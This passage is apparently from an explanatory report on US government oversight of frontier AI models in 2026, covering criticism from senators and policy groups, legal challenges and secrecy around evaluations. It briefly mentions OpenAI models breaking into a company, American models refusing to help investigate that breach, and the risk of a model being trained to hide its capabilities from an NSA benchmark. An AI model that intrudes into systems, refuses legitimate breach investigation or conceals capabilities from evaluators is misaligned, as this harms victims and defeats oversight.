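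The pattern also doesn't show that officials think loss of control is unlikely. The NSA has experts on hacking and codes and can test whether a model breaks into a computer. Nobody has an equally clear test for loss of control, so officials might worry about it and still have no office ready to act.

### Criticism and the government's defense

Critics on both sides of the pacing debate object to how the government made these decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because companies learn the rules only after breaking them. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made company by company. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, feared that future regulation would resemble the "chaotic" Fable ban.

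In August, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators asked what standards officials used, how a company could appeal, and what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model by threatening export controls. They supported action against dangerous models but thought unpredictable rules would push customers toward Chinese ones. They noted that shares in one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June 12 order, though share prices can rise for many reasons. Their better example was the company that OpenAI's models broke into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American ones refused to help.

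The legal objection is stronger against some measures than others. Just Security expected courts to block any licensing system based on the executive order alone. But Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, so a company that received a letter like Anthropic's would find it much harder to win in court. Requests are even harder to challenge, because officials can say the company agreed.

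The administration presents this as cooperation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's choice to lead a task force on "super intelligence," wrote that cooperation between companies and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security." VandeHei thought the government's handling of the encryption problem looked like "smart, proactive thinking."

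Some of the secrecy can be justified. A company that knew the questions on the NSA's benchmark could train its model to hide what it can do, and a public description of the cryptographic flaws would help attackers. But neither reason explains why the government hasn't published the general framework, which could set out who decides, how long a review may last and how companies can appeal without revealing any test questions.
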